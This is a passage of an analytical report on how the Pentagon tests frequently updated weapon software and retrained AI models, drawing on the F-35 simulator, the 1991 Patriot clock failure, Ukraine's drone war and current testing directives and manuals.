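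A government team took over work on the simulator from Lockheed Martin in 2015 and expected to finish in 2017. It underestimated how hard it would be to combine so many models, and for six years the completion date slipped by almost a year each year. In May 2021, reviewers from three research institutions concluded that the project needed more money and staff. Officials accredited the simulator, with limitations, on 1 September 2023, when it still had 65 known deficiencies. DOT&E judged that the testers could work around these, and the pilots completed all 64 trials that month.

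In *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert regard the finished simulator as a gold standard. They note that it became operational only after factories had built more than 1,000 F-35s, which made the faults found in testing more expensive to correct.

The simulator was also out of date by then. It represented 30R02, which pilots had flown in open-air trials in 2018 and 2019, while squadrons had been receiving 30R07 since 2022. Testers could not use it for 30R06 or 30R07. The team began installing a model of 30R08 in August 2024 and planned to have it accredited in early fiscal 2027, about five years after that release first flew. This would still be much quicker than the first accreditation, so the team has probably learned from that experience. But DOT&E had wanted a newly accredited model for every six-month release.

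The simulator has therefore been valuable for battles that nobody could stage in the air, but much less useful for avoiding test flights, because each new release needs an updated model and the updated model needs new flight data. In 2020 DOT&E advised other programmes that hoped to save time with a "digital twin", a detailed virtual copy of a system, to study the F-35's experience first. In its March 2026 annual report, DOT&E still wanted more simulation because live tests cannot cover every combat scenario, but only if the simulations are continuously validated against physical tests.

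### GAO's review of test policy

GAO's report of December 2025 suggests that the F-35's difficulty is part of a more general problem. GAO compared the Pentagon's binding test policies with four practices from its work on leading companies. Those companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, share digital models with the testers and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon's policies for software programmes and urgent purchases included some of these practices. Its policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapon systems, largely did not. The individual services' policies went no further, and GAO found similar gaps in the planning documents of the weapon programmes it examined.

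GAO made 13 recommendations, including that the Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force write these practices into policy. The Pentagon did not fully accept six of them, but GAO stands by all 13. In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the Pentagon to modernise its test infrastructure, make testing more adaptable and reduce oversight of tests. GAO had sent its draft to the Pentagon months earlier and did not assess whether these changes would help.

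The F-35 gives some support to GAO's advice, because the programme adopted the timetable of iterative development without much of its discipline. DOT&E complained that the programme did not clearly define what each release had to do, test it in a focused way or deliver everything it had promised. But the Joint Simulation Environment shows that giving testers good digital models, as GAO recommends, can take years and a great deal of flight data. Policy can require the programme to involve testers earlier, but they will still need aircraft, and in March 2026 DOT&E forecast that the programme would not have enough aircraft to fly its operational tests in realistic formations.

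## The military cost of slow updates, from Patriot in 1991 to Ukraine's drones

The F-35 programme caused some of its own trouble by releasing software before testers had finished with it. Waiting for the testers also does harm, and in wartime people can die because of it. The opponent keeps changing its equipment, so a version that worked when officials approved it may stop working while its replacement is still in testing. People who want faster updates argue that a sensible test policy must count the losses from delay as well as those from faulty software. The Pentagon adopted their argument in its AI strategy of January 2026.

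### Why an approved version loses value

A weapon with a frozen baseline can become less effective as the enemy adapts. This happened in Ukraine to Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, although nobody had altered it. Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024), a blog post, quotes a statement to Congress by Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the shell hit its targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that Ukraine had stopped using some Western guided munitions after similar falls in accuracy. The shell's old test results were still correct for the test conditions, but those conditions no longer existed at the front.

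Patt added that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. Enemy engineers usually start on a countermeasure only after they have encountered the weapon, so a month of testing doesn't use up its useful life, but it does leave troops with the old, less effective version for another month. The delay does more harm when the new version responds to something specific that the enemy is doing now. Suppose an army changes its jammers every eight weeks, and the other side's engineers need two weeks to write new software. A four-week test leaves two weeks in which the new software is useful, and a six-week test leaves none.

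A flawed update can also be much better than the version it replaces. If jamming stops nine drones in ten, holding back an update that defeats the jamming but crashes one drone in five will lose more drones than it saves. Slow certification could also put more untested equipment at the front, because soldiers don't always wait for approval. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French research institute Ifri, found that new tactics against drones in Ukraine consistently came from the units, often before formal procurement could respond.

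Software can prepare an old weapon for a threat that its designers never considered. In May 2023 Ukrainian forces used the Patriot, an air-defence system from the 1970s, to shoot down a Russian hypersonic missile. Defense One (2023) reported that Jim Taiclet, the head of Lockheed Martin, credited software upgrades. Lockheed makes interceptors for the Patriot, so he had an interest in that explanation, but upgrades had changed the system a great deal since its first war against missiles, in 1991, when a software correction arrived too late.

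### The Patriot's clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit that protected the nearby air base, did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the battery's computer.

When a Patriot's radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the software predicts where the object will be a moment later and then checks only that small area, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the system tracks it as a Scud. The software calculates the range gate's position from the missile's speed and the time of the last detection.

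The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the program cut the digits off:

stored value = 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) ≈ 0.0999999046

Each tick therefore lost about 0.0000000954 seconds. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times, and the error grew to about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO calculated how far the window moved:

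| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Israeli crews had recorded a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. The Army's Patriot Project Office told GAO that the system loses its target when the shift reaches 50 per cent. Since the shift grows in proportion to running time, the system would reach that point after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

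But the rounding error cannot be the whole explanation. To follow a missile, the software needs the time between two radar pulses. If both readings are 0.34 seconds slow, the errors almost cancel, just as a runner can time a lap with a watch that is five minutes slow. Skeel reported in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992) that a software update had stopped the errors from cancelling. The update added a more accurate way of converting the clock time, but the Army's programmers did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The program then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the full 0.34 seconds went into the result. GAO's report does not mention this. If Skeel is right, an incomplete improvement made a harmless imprecision dangerous, as happened later with some of the F-35's fixes.

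### Ten days to deliver a correction

The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot at Soviet aircraft in Europe, flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place and faced Scud missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. The Army learned more about the Scud from each launch and changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict. It could hardly have run a full operational test before each change.

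The Project Office received the Israeli data on 11 February and released a corrected version on 16 February. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike. Army officials told GAO that arranging air and ground transport in wartime caused the delay. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which drew on internal Army documents, reports that the tape reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February but nobody installed it in Alpha Battery's computer until after the attack. Both dates could be right if the tape spent two days travelling within the country. Crews also had to shut a battery down for an hour or two to install new software, which was hard to arrange when missiles could arrive at any time.

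Those who want faster updates can point out that a correction existed for nine days while the soldiers who needed it went without. This is a strong argument for faster distribution but a weaker one for shorter tests because, by the Army's account, testing did not delay the tape.

The fault had also escaped all the earlier testing. Running the system for 20 hours against simulated Scuds should have revealed it, but the Project Office assumed that crews would not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. GAO mentions an endurance test only among the measures that followed the war. An earlier test could have led crews to restart the computer regularly, which took 60 to 90 seconds, set the clock back to zero and needed no new software. On 21 February the office warned Patriot users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. It had the Israeli figures but had not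 used them to calculate a limit. American commanders had also decided against attaching data recorders to their own Patriots because they feared the recorders would shut the system down, so the Army depended on Israel for the measurements.

A timely correction might not have saved the people in the barracks. The Seattle Times reported that Army investigators thought the software fault was the most likely cause but did not expect ever to know for certain, and Skeel noted serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. GAO also found poor testing beyond the Patriot. In a wider review of the Pentagon's mission-critical software, it found that programmes often tested against inaccurate models or did not test the whole system together.

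### Measure and countermeasure in Ukraine

The Gulf War ended within days of the strike on Dhahran, but in Ukraine both sides have had years to answer each other's changes. Brull (2026), who heads the company FibreCoat, wrote in the Kyiv Independent that every drone innovation by one side has prompted one from the other. Kostiuk and colleagues trace the sequence at the front. Ukrainian units began using small commercial drones for reconnaissance in spring 2022, and Russia responded with jammers on trucks. In 2023 both sides turned to first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target by live video, while jammers shrank from several tonnes to between 1 and 30 kilograms. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable came next, and jamming has no effect on them because they use no radio link.

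Estimates of the speed of this cycle vary. The war correspondent David Kirichenko, quoted by CEPA, a Washington research institute, puts it at a few months and sometimes a few weeks. In September 2026 Maria Berlinska, who runs a Ukrainian drone-training project, told UNITED24 Media that technology at the front could change within several months. *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* quotes her as saying, "Whoever is faster is more likely to stay alive." These are the impressions of people close to the war, and they cover small changes, such as a new radio frequency, as well as large ones. The fibre-optic drone took much longer. Ukraine began experimenting with it in 2022 but struggled to produce it in quantity, and Russia started mass production only in November 2024.

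The dates are clearer for the 2026 contest over long-range drones. Russia sends one-way attack drones called Shaheds against Ukrainian cities. According to Euromaidan Press, the Ukrainian expert Serhii Beskrestnov said that by August Ukraine was intercepting 92 to 96 per cent of the petrol-engined type deep behind the front, which pushed Russia towards faster versions with jet engines. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reported that 70 per cent of the 96 strike drones in an attack on 28 August were jets. Nearly half of the jets had got through at the start of the summer, and *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* (Mukhina, 2026) gave about the same proportion on 6 October. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reported that by 3 December Ukraine had raised its interception rate from 50–60 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. Russia's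 advantage therefore lasted roughly half a year.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of a slow response. The August attack included about 67 jet drones. At the old interception rate, 27 to 34 of them would have got through, compared with about 15 at the rate of 77.4 per cent that Muchitsch cites from the Ukrainian General Staff. The difference is 12 to 18 drones for each attack of that size. But it is unclear how much of the improvement came from software, and Ukraine may have spent most of those months building interceptors and only a small part of them on testing.

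Updating quickly does not guarantee success either. In May 2026 Russia was fitting some Shaheds with jammers to disrupt Ukraine's interceptor drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* cited an American analyst who thought the early results looked mixed.

### What changes in a drone, and who tests it

Many of the fastest changes have nothing to do with machine learning. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian radio software that shows the pilot when the enemy is jamming, lets the crew change frequencies and switches channels automatically. An engineer can read the code for a new frequency plan and try it on a range, where a broken link is obvious at once. Other changes are to hardware. CEPA reports that thermal cameras began to replace ordinary ones on a significant share of Ukraine's small drones after Russian vehicles entered the town of Pokrovsk.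 A new camera does affect a learned model, because a model trained on daylight pictures may not recognise a truck in infrared.

Some Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so that they can retrain them quickly and run them on cheap chips, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Models that recognise targets need a continuous supply of new pictures because the enemy keeps improving its camouflage and decoys. There is little public information on how often companies retrain a model or how many of the new versions are worse.

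CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of reaching its target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so a crew often needs one or two drones where it once needed eight or nine. Not all of this software uses machine learning. Kostiuk and colleagues describe add-on computers that take over for the last few hundred metres of an attack, when jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link. The simpler ones follow a patch of contrast in the camera image. Only the more advanced ones use a trained model to tell one type of object from another, so only they raise the problem of certifying a retrained version.

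Such models were rare at first. Ukraine set out to buy 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. They are now spreading. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that by October 2026 both sides were using AI-powered drones, and that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027. If he is right, experience with radios will be a less reliable guide to the risks of quick updates.

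Soldiers and developers do much of the testing. Kostiuk and colleagues describe direct exchanges between engineers, soldiers and repair crews, in which the armed forces both use and criticise each product. CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* quotes an assessment that a product can go from prototype to the front within weeks. In 2025 Brave1, a Ukrainian government agency for military start-ups, opened the "Test in Ukraine" programme. Foreign companies can use it to test drones and AI in conditions close to combat and hear directly from front-line users, according to CEPA.

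In January 2026 Brave1 added the Dataroom, which gives developers labelled pictures from the war for training and validating models. They include ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets in different weather and at different times of day. By June more than 100 companies had access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. These pictures are a much better basis for testing than most peacetime developers have. But the ministry doesn't say whether it keeps any back as an independent test set. Without one, a company could get a high score on pictures that its model had been trained on.

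The ministry also reports that one Brave1 participant can automate 95 per cent of the process of intercepting a drone, but this figure does not measure how often the interceptor hits its target.

### Whether others could copy Ukraine

Ukraine can release unfinished products partly because losing some of them does little harm. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukrainian companies were producing 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, and the armed forces used more than 200,000 a month. If a bad update ruined 100 drones, Ukraine would lose less than 0.05 per cent of the number it uses in a month, whereas a bad update to a fighter aircraft could kill the pilot.

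A drone's low price, however, limits the damage only when the drone fails to reach its target. If a retrained model mistakes an ambulance for a military truck, a cheap drone endangers the people inside as much as an expensive one would. Some robots are also too scarce to waste, even in Ukraine. Kostiuk and colleagues write that Ukrainian forces treat ground robots as disposable, yet a unit usually has only two or three for every 30 soldiers and cannot risk one to rescue another.

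War also provides quick feedback. A crew that flies every day may learn by evening whether a new version keeps its link. Peacetime forces have much less data to learn from and don't always save it. The US Navy's surface forces have complained, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that they capture only "minuscule percentages" of the relevant data, too little to train a model. Some countries hope to learn from Ukraine's experience instead. Britain signed an agreement on 24 August 2026 that will give it access to Avengers Labs, a Ukrainian collection of labelled combat images. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that British officials are also considering the collection for decision support. The images should help, although Kostiuk and colleagues warn that a future war is unlikely to have the same terrain, climate and countermeasures.

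Combat feedback also exposes some faults more readily than others. A pilot notices at once when the video freezes. If a model overlooks one truck in ten, the crew may never learn that the truck was there, and a drone that explodes on the wrong vehicle destroys part of the evidence. Alpha Battery's crew did not discover the clock fault during the battery's 100 hours of operation in a war zone.

Finally, a drone crew can often change a radio without changing anything else, whereas fixes to the F-35 sometimes broke other functions. A peacetime force with expensive weapons whose parts depend heavily on one another therefore lacks the conditions that make Ukraine's quick releases tolerable.

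Such a force could still be at war next month and have to update its weapons quickly without having practised, which is a good reason to prepare faster tests in peacetime. DOT&E accepts that threats are changing at an unprecedented pace and concludes that the Pentagon must invest more in test equipment that can imitate them. Berlinska would like Ukraine's engineers to forecast Russian developments six months to a year ahead. Good forecasts would also give testers time to build the right tests before the results are needed.

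### When a test is worth the wait

How long to test depends partly on arithmetic. A test is worth its delay when

days of delay × loss per day < chance of catching a defect × cost of the defect

This example of the formula uses invented numbers and counts losses on both sides in vehicles. Suppose a test takes ten days and the army loses two vehicles a day while it waits for the new version, for a total of 20. If the test has a 5 per cent chance of catching a defect that would destroy 1,000 vehicles, it saves 50 on average, so the army should wait. If the defect would destroy only 100 vehicles, the test saves 5 on average, and the army should field the new version at once.

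The army might also run a shorter test. With the smaller defect, it would lose four vehicles during a two-day test, but the test would still save five if it found the defect as reliably as the longer one. Sending the new version to a single unit first would also limit the losses from a defect.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catching a defect. It is the chance that the defect exists multiplied by the chance that the test would find it, so 5 per cent could mean a 10 per cent chance of a defect and a test that would find it half the time. The risk is especially hard to judge for a retrained model, because a reviewer cannot read the change. Commanders can count the vehicles they lose each day, so they may give those losses too much weight. The formula also treats all losses as interchangeable, which is hard to defend when it compares the loss of drones with harm to civilians.

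Only the delay that a test adds should count against testing. The Patriot correction took ten days to travel from the United States to Dhahran. The Army could have used about four of those days to run the old and new versions side by side for 100 hours without delaying delivery. The old version would have begun to lose its targets after about 20 hours, and the Project Office could then have told every battery how often to restart its computer.

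## The Pentagon's rules for testing models that change

How long a new version has to wait depends partly on which tests the Pentagon requires. Its binding rules on autonomous weapons, AI and software all call for more testing when a system changes, but none gives a measure of how large a change must be before the old test results stop counting. They leave that judgement to officials, who often run the programme themselves.

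### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, such as a missile that homes in on a target its operator picked. The Pentagon issued the first version in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

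The directive's testing section applies to every such weapon, however the Pentagon buys it and whether or not the test office oversees it. On paper this goes further than the law, which automatically requires an operational test before full production only for large programmes.

The directive treats the ability to change quickly as a safety feature. Testers must confirm that programmers can rapidly adapt a weapon's algorithms to new data. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, reviewing officials must also check that programmers can correct unintended behaviour in good time. A weapon whose model nobody could retrain would have trouble passing these checks.

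After the initial operational test, any change must go through "appropriate" testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Programmes must use the best methods available, with automated tools whenever feasible. This amounts to regression testing, although the directive doesn't use that term or mention machine learning by name. The tests must also identify any new "operating states", meaning new values of the variables that describe the system's status. The test office can order further tests of each new or revised state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

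These terms suit programmed software better than a learned model. An armed drone that circles over an area might have four states: search, track, attack and return. If engineers add a fifth state, in which the drone attacks again after a miss, testers plainly have something new to examine. If they retrain the recognition model instead, the drone has the same four states and can still pass from searching to tracking, but it may now start tracking when it sees an ambulance. The directive's definitions would let a programme office report that no operating state had changed. They would also let a critic answer that the drone's ability to move between states had changed, because an ambulance could not trigger the move before.

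Even on the narrow reading, the retrained drone needs some testing, because the general duty covers any change. But the directive does not define "appropriate". It assigns the test office to oversee standards for such tests, and it requires the service that owns the weapon to watch for changes in design or surroundings that call for more testing.

### New approval for a modified weapon

Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense directive requires a new review of a modified version if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, enough to fall outside the scope of the earlier approval.

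That last condition makes the wording of the first approval important. Approval of a drone with version 3 of its recognition model arguably does not cover version 4, but approval of a drone whose developers will retrain the model as needed could cover many versions. Programme managers in a hurry therefore have a strong reason to ask for the broader wording. A service can ask a working group from several Pentagon offices whether a changed weapon needs a new review, but the directive does not require it to.

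Many systems do not have to go through the review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some supervised defences against incoming attacks. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft or systems that are not weapons. A model that labels vehicles in pictures from a reconnaissance drone would therefore not have to meet the directive's testing rules, even if a commander later used the labels to choose targets.

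CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should apply to software that selects targets and directs weapons as much as to the drone that strikes, because the directive defines autonomy by whether a human chooses the target. This change would extend the testing duties to a large class of models that developers can update without modifying a weapon.

The Pentagon had a chance to make this change in 2026. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June gave it 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. The update was still pending in late July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have missed the deadline or kept the text from the public. Outsiders cannot tell whether any revision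 covers retraining, so the 2023 version remains the best guide.

Lawyers must also review the purchase or modification of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, in particular under the law of war. Weapons that need senior approval get a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding. Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum size for a modification, so on a literal reading a lawyer would have to review every retrained version. The lawyer would depend on testers for facts such as how often the model mistakes an ambulance, which the law of war protects, for a military truck. A legal finding based on tests of version 1 therefore applies to version 2 only to the extent that those test results do.

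### The manual on testing AI

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.101, is much more specific about models. The test office issued it in December 2024. It requires operational testing to keep pace with the development of the model and to continue after fielding. It also divides a programme's data into four sets:

| Data set | Use | Do developers see it? |
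|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it | Yes |
| Validation | Developers check the learning and adjust settings | Yes |
| Test | Developers and testers measure the finished model | Yes |
| Independent test | Testers judge performance in realistic missions | No |

The independent test set must not share any examples with the other sets. It should contain conditions that resemble the training data, conditions that are new to the model, and some faulty inputs. According to the manual, it should also grow over time. This is sensible because the enemy will bring new vehicles, but it makes model versions harder to compare. Suppose version 1 labels 95 per cent of 1,000 photographs correctly, the testers add 500 harder ones, and version 2 scores 92 per cent on all 1,500. Version 2 may be worse, or the harder photographs may explain the lower score. The testers can find out by running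 version 1 on the new photographs too, although the manual does not explicitly describe this step.

The manual also says that training a model several times on the same data may produce different models, which experiments have since confirmed. To identify a version, the programme must therefore keep the weights as well as a record of the data. Tests of one model also do not automatically apply to another trained on the same photographs. But this passage is in a list of what testing the model on its own "may" include. The only model testing the manual requires is testing as part of the complete system.

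The same list allows developers to repeat the training until a model reaches the required performance, which has a statistical drawback. Suppose a model must label 90 per cent of photographs correctly, and the developers' method produces models that really manage 89 per cent. In a test on 1,000 photographs, such a model passes by luck about one time in six. If the developers train ten models and test each on fresh photographs, the chance that at least one passes is

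1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 84 per cent

The independent test set protects against models that pass by luck, because luck on one test does not improve a model's chances on another. The protection weakens if developers may keep submitting new models until one passes the independent test too.

Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the models, including whether they do so during a test event. They must identify the regression tests and other checks that training makes necessary, and track changes by recording versions of the data and the model. They must also describe how the system's performance is changing and how those changes relate to earlier tests. This last requirement comes closest to settling whether version 1's results still count for version 2, but it only requires testers to address the question and gives them no method for answering it.

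Differential testing, a technique listed in the Department of Defense manual, would help. Testers give the same inputs to similar programs and treat any disagreement as a possible fault. They could run the old and new versions on 10,000 unlabelled photographs from the front. If the two disagree on 300, a person needs to examine only those 300 to find the negative flips, which are inputs that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The method misses mistakes that both versions make, and it covers only situations that someone has photographed.

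The manual also tells testers to consider what happens when developers compress or convert a model for different hardware. A small drone's chip may need rounded weights, for instance, and rounding can change some of the model's answers. One retrained model could then reach the field in several slightly different versions, which testers may have to compare.

### Who decides when to test again

Under the manual, the programme manager writes the criteria that trigger renewed operational testing after fielding. One reason for this choice is that the manager knows the system well. But the manager is also responsible for its cost and schedule, and could set the triggers too high. For example, if the criterion is a fall of five percentage points in overall accuracy and one photograph in 100 shows an ambulance, a new version could mislabel every ambulance and lose only one point, which would not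 trigger new testing.

The test office reviews and approves the test documents for programmes on its oversight list, so it can object to a weak trigger. The manual does not give the office an equivalent check on programmes outside that list, which is shrinking.

If a fielded model performs badly, testers should be able to rely on automatic alerts, a way to disengage the system, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The Department of Defense manual on software adds that operational testers must confirm under realistic conditions that rollback works. Rollback restores a learned model along with all its test evidence, but conditions may have changed since those tests. Along with removing the errors that retraining introduced, it brings back the ones that retraining fixed. If developers retrained the model because the enemy had changed its camouflage, the earlier version will again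 overlook the camouflaged vehicles.

Manual 5000.101 excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions lead to a goal, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The test office promised to update the manual once test procedures for these methods had matured, but it is unclear whether it has done so.

The exclusion affects weapons, since the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the uses of reinforcement learning. The guidebook introduces the method but leaves fuller coverage, and the specific problems of testing generative AI, to later editions. Directive 3000.09 still requires tests of weapons trained this way, but testers cannot rely on the manual's more detailed rules.

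### What the 2026 instruction adds

The newest of the binding rules is the Department of War's Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), issued by the Chief Information Officer and effective from 8 September 2026. It covers nearly all of the department's software outside research and early prototyping, and directs programmes to test continuously instead of only at the end.

The instruction requires operational testers to accept validated results from automated tests, along with security scans and data from systems in use, "as test evidence of sufficient operational fidelity". This could mean that testers must treat all such data as realistic enough, or that they need to accept only the data that are realistic enough. The second reading leaves the judgement to the testers. It also fits better with the software manual, which the instruction directs programmes to follow and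 which requires an independent operational test when the development data are insufficient. But a programme manager who is short of time could cite the first reading. The instruction does not specify who validates the results.

A service must define measurable benchmarks for each "AI-enabled capability", verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and monitor them for as long as the capability is in use. These duties appear under the heading of AI in software development, so they may apply only to the tools that programmers use, but the wording suggests a broader scope. A broad reading would be valuable. The instruction does not specify whether every retrained version counts as a new deployment. If it does, each version would have to pass the benchmarks before reaching its users, and automated tests could often check this within hours. The service that wants the software also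 sets the benchmarks, within Pentagon policy and industry standards.

Monitoring is harder than the instruction suggests, because in combat there is often nobody to supply the correct labels. Staff can instead label a small sample by hand or watch for signs of trouble, such as new pictures that look unlike the training data. These signs show that conditions have changed, but not how many of the model's labels are wrong.

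Programmes must also record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software. The criteria for continuous authorization do not mention training data, so this record could fill part of that gap. But this requirement, too, may cover only the AI that helps programmers, not the photographs used to train a fielded recognition model.

The Department of War accepts automated evidence as only part of what a programme needs for cybersecurity, and still requires periodic, independent government tests. The instruction is less explicit about independent tests of whether a model labels vehicles correctly, and relies on the existing rules for operational testing to cover them.

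### How much change is too much?

A threshold would be difficult to write, for some of the reasons the Department of Defense guidebook explains. Testers of ordinary equipment try a few conditions and infer the rest. If an aircraft handles well at 600 and at 700 kilometres an hour, it will probably handle well at 650. Testers can't always make that inference with a learned model. A small change in the picture can produce a very different answer, and the failures may be scattered among easy cases instead of occurring at the limits of the system's abilities.

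The guidebook therefore advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and to cover both in regression tests if a system keeps learning in use. It adds that rapid configuration changes make it even harder to generalize from a particular test. The guidebook is advice for government test teams and, unlike the directive, the manuals and the instruction, is not binding.

If the Pentagon wanted a rule for when old test evidence expires, it would do better to count how many answers change on a fixed set of photographs. Neither the number of changed weights nor the amount of new training data would be a good measure. The old evidence might remain valid if no more than 2 per cent of the new version's answers differ, which allows 20 changes on 1,000 photographs. But if ten of those photographs show ambulances, a new version could mislabel all ten and still be within the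 limit. The rule would therefore need a separate limit for each dangerous kind of error, and the test set would need many more photographs of ambulances.

A single limit for the whole department would make little sense, because a mistake in sorting pictures of spare parts does less harm than a mistake in a missile. It is therefore fair to leave the matter to judgement. But two programmes could then make the same change, one could repeat its operational test while the other ran automated checks overnight, and both could plausibly say they had followed the rules. Officials could reduce this variation without waiting for Congress, because Directive 3000.09 already makes the test office responsible for standards on testing changes and the under secretary for research responsible for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

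### Continuous testing and independence

Reformers, including the Defense Science Board and Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, would rather keep producing new evidence than decide when old evidence expires. The rules and guidance now include some of their ideas. Schmidt approved the AI and software manuals as head of the test office. Collins and Senechal had proposed treating testing as a continuum, and Collins signed the guidebook that adopts their approach.

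Under this approach, testers join a project before development begins and keep revising one assessment as results arrive from the contractor, the pipeline, simulators, exercises and the field. Suppose developers retrain a recognition model on Monday. The pipeline tests it that night, the testers run it on the independent test set on Tuesday, and one unit tries it in an exercise later in the week. The testers start from their assessment of the previous version and update it with these results, so they have at least some evidence about the new version before the next one replaces it. Occasionally, they also test the whole weapon with an ordinary crew.

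The main objection is that much of this evidence comes from the developers whose work the testers are judging. Even honest developers who misunderstand how soldiers will use a system are likely to build the same misunderstanding into their tests. The Patriot's Project Office, for example, assumed that crews would not run a battery for more than eight hours. If it had automated its tests in 1991, it might well have stopped each one before then, and every version would have passed.

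The Department of Defense expects a contractor that owns a software factory to run many of the tests. If operational testers accept those results in place of some of their own trials, the contractor supplies part of the evidence for the operational evaluation, even though the law generally bars its employees from taking part in operational tests.

The rules contain some safeguards. Programme managers must give testers access to the contractor's test environments, scripts and results, and a chance to comment on its test plans. Under the 2026 instruction, developmental and operational testers may share data but must evaluate the data separately. Separate evaluation helps when the two groups would draw different conclusions from the same trial, but neither group can evaluate a situation that nobody tested. Under the software manual, operational testers are expected to work inside the development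 process only "as resources allow", and the test office has been losing staff.

Reformers can reply that a fully independent test is of little use if nobody runs it. Block 20, the planning software for air operations centres, had no operational test for at least three years after crews began using it. Evidence from its developers would have been better than none, provided someone outside the programme could check it.

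For a model that works on stored pictures, speed and independence conflict less than this debate suggests. Testers who have their own labelled photographs and a copy of the new weights can run every version themselves within hours, without relying on the developer's score. Their independence then depends mostly on who holds the photographs, so the requirement to keep the independent test set secret is probably the most useful clause in any of these rules. That clause does not help with testing the rest of the weapon. Testers need troops and a range to learn how a crew reacts to a wrong label or how an enemy exploits one, and neither the AI manual nor the 2026 instruction specifies how often they must return to the range.

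## Experiments that train the same model more than once

Testers could return to the range less often if officials approved the training pipeline instead of each model it produces. The Pentagon already does something similar for cybersecurity. Under continuous authorization, officials assess the software factory and then allow its releases. Missile testers similarly fire a few missiles from a production line and accept the rest. This reasoning applies to a training pipeline only if its models are as alike as those missiles, which researchers can check by running one pipeline several times and comparing the resulting models.

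### Chance and new data

A retrained model differs from its predecessor because of new data, such as photographs of an armoured car that the enemy has just introduced, and because of chance. Before training starts, the computer sets the model's weights to random numbers. It then shuffles the photographs and usually flips or crops some of them at random. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so developers who change only the seed get a different model from the same photographs.

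Developers who keep the seed, the data and every setting the same can get the same weights again. That is useful to an accident investigator, but not to anyone who needs a better model. Keeping the seed stops helping once anything else changes. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained pairs of image classifiers from the same seed, but first multiplied a single weight in one model of each pair by 1.001. The trained models disagreed on 5.14 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 5.19 per cent for pairs with different seeds. Changing only the first batch of pictures had a similar effect.

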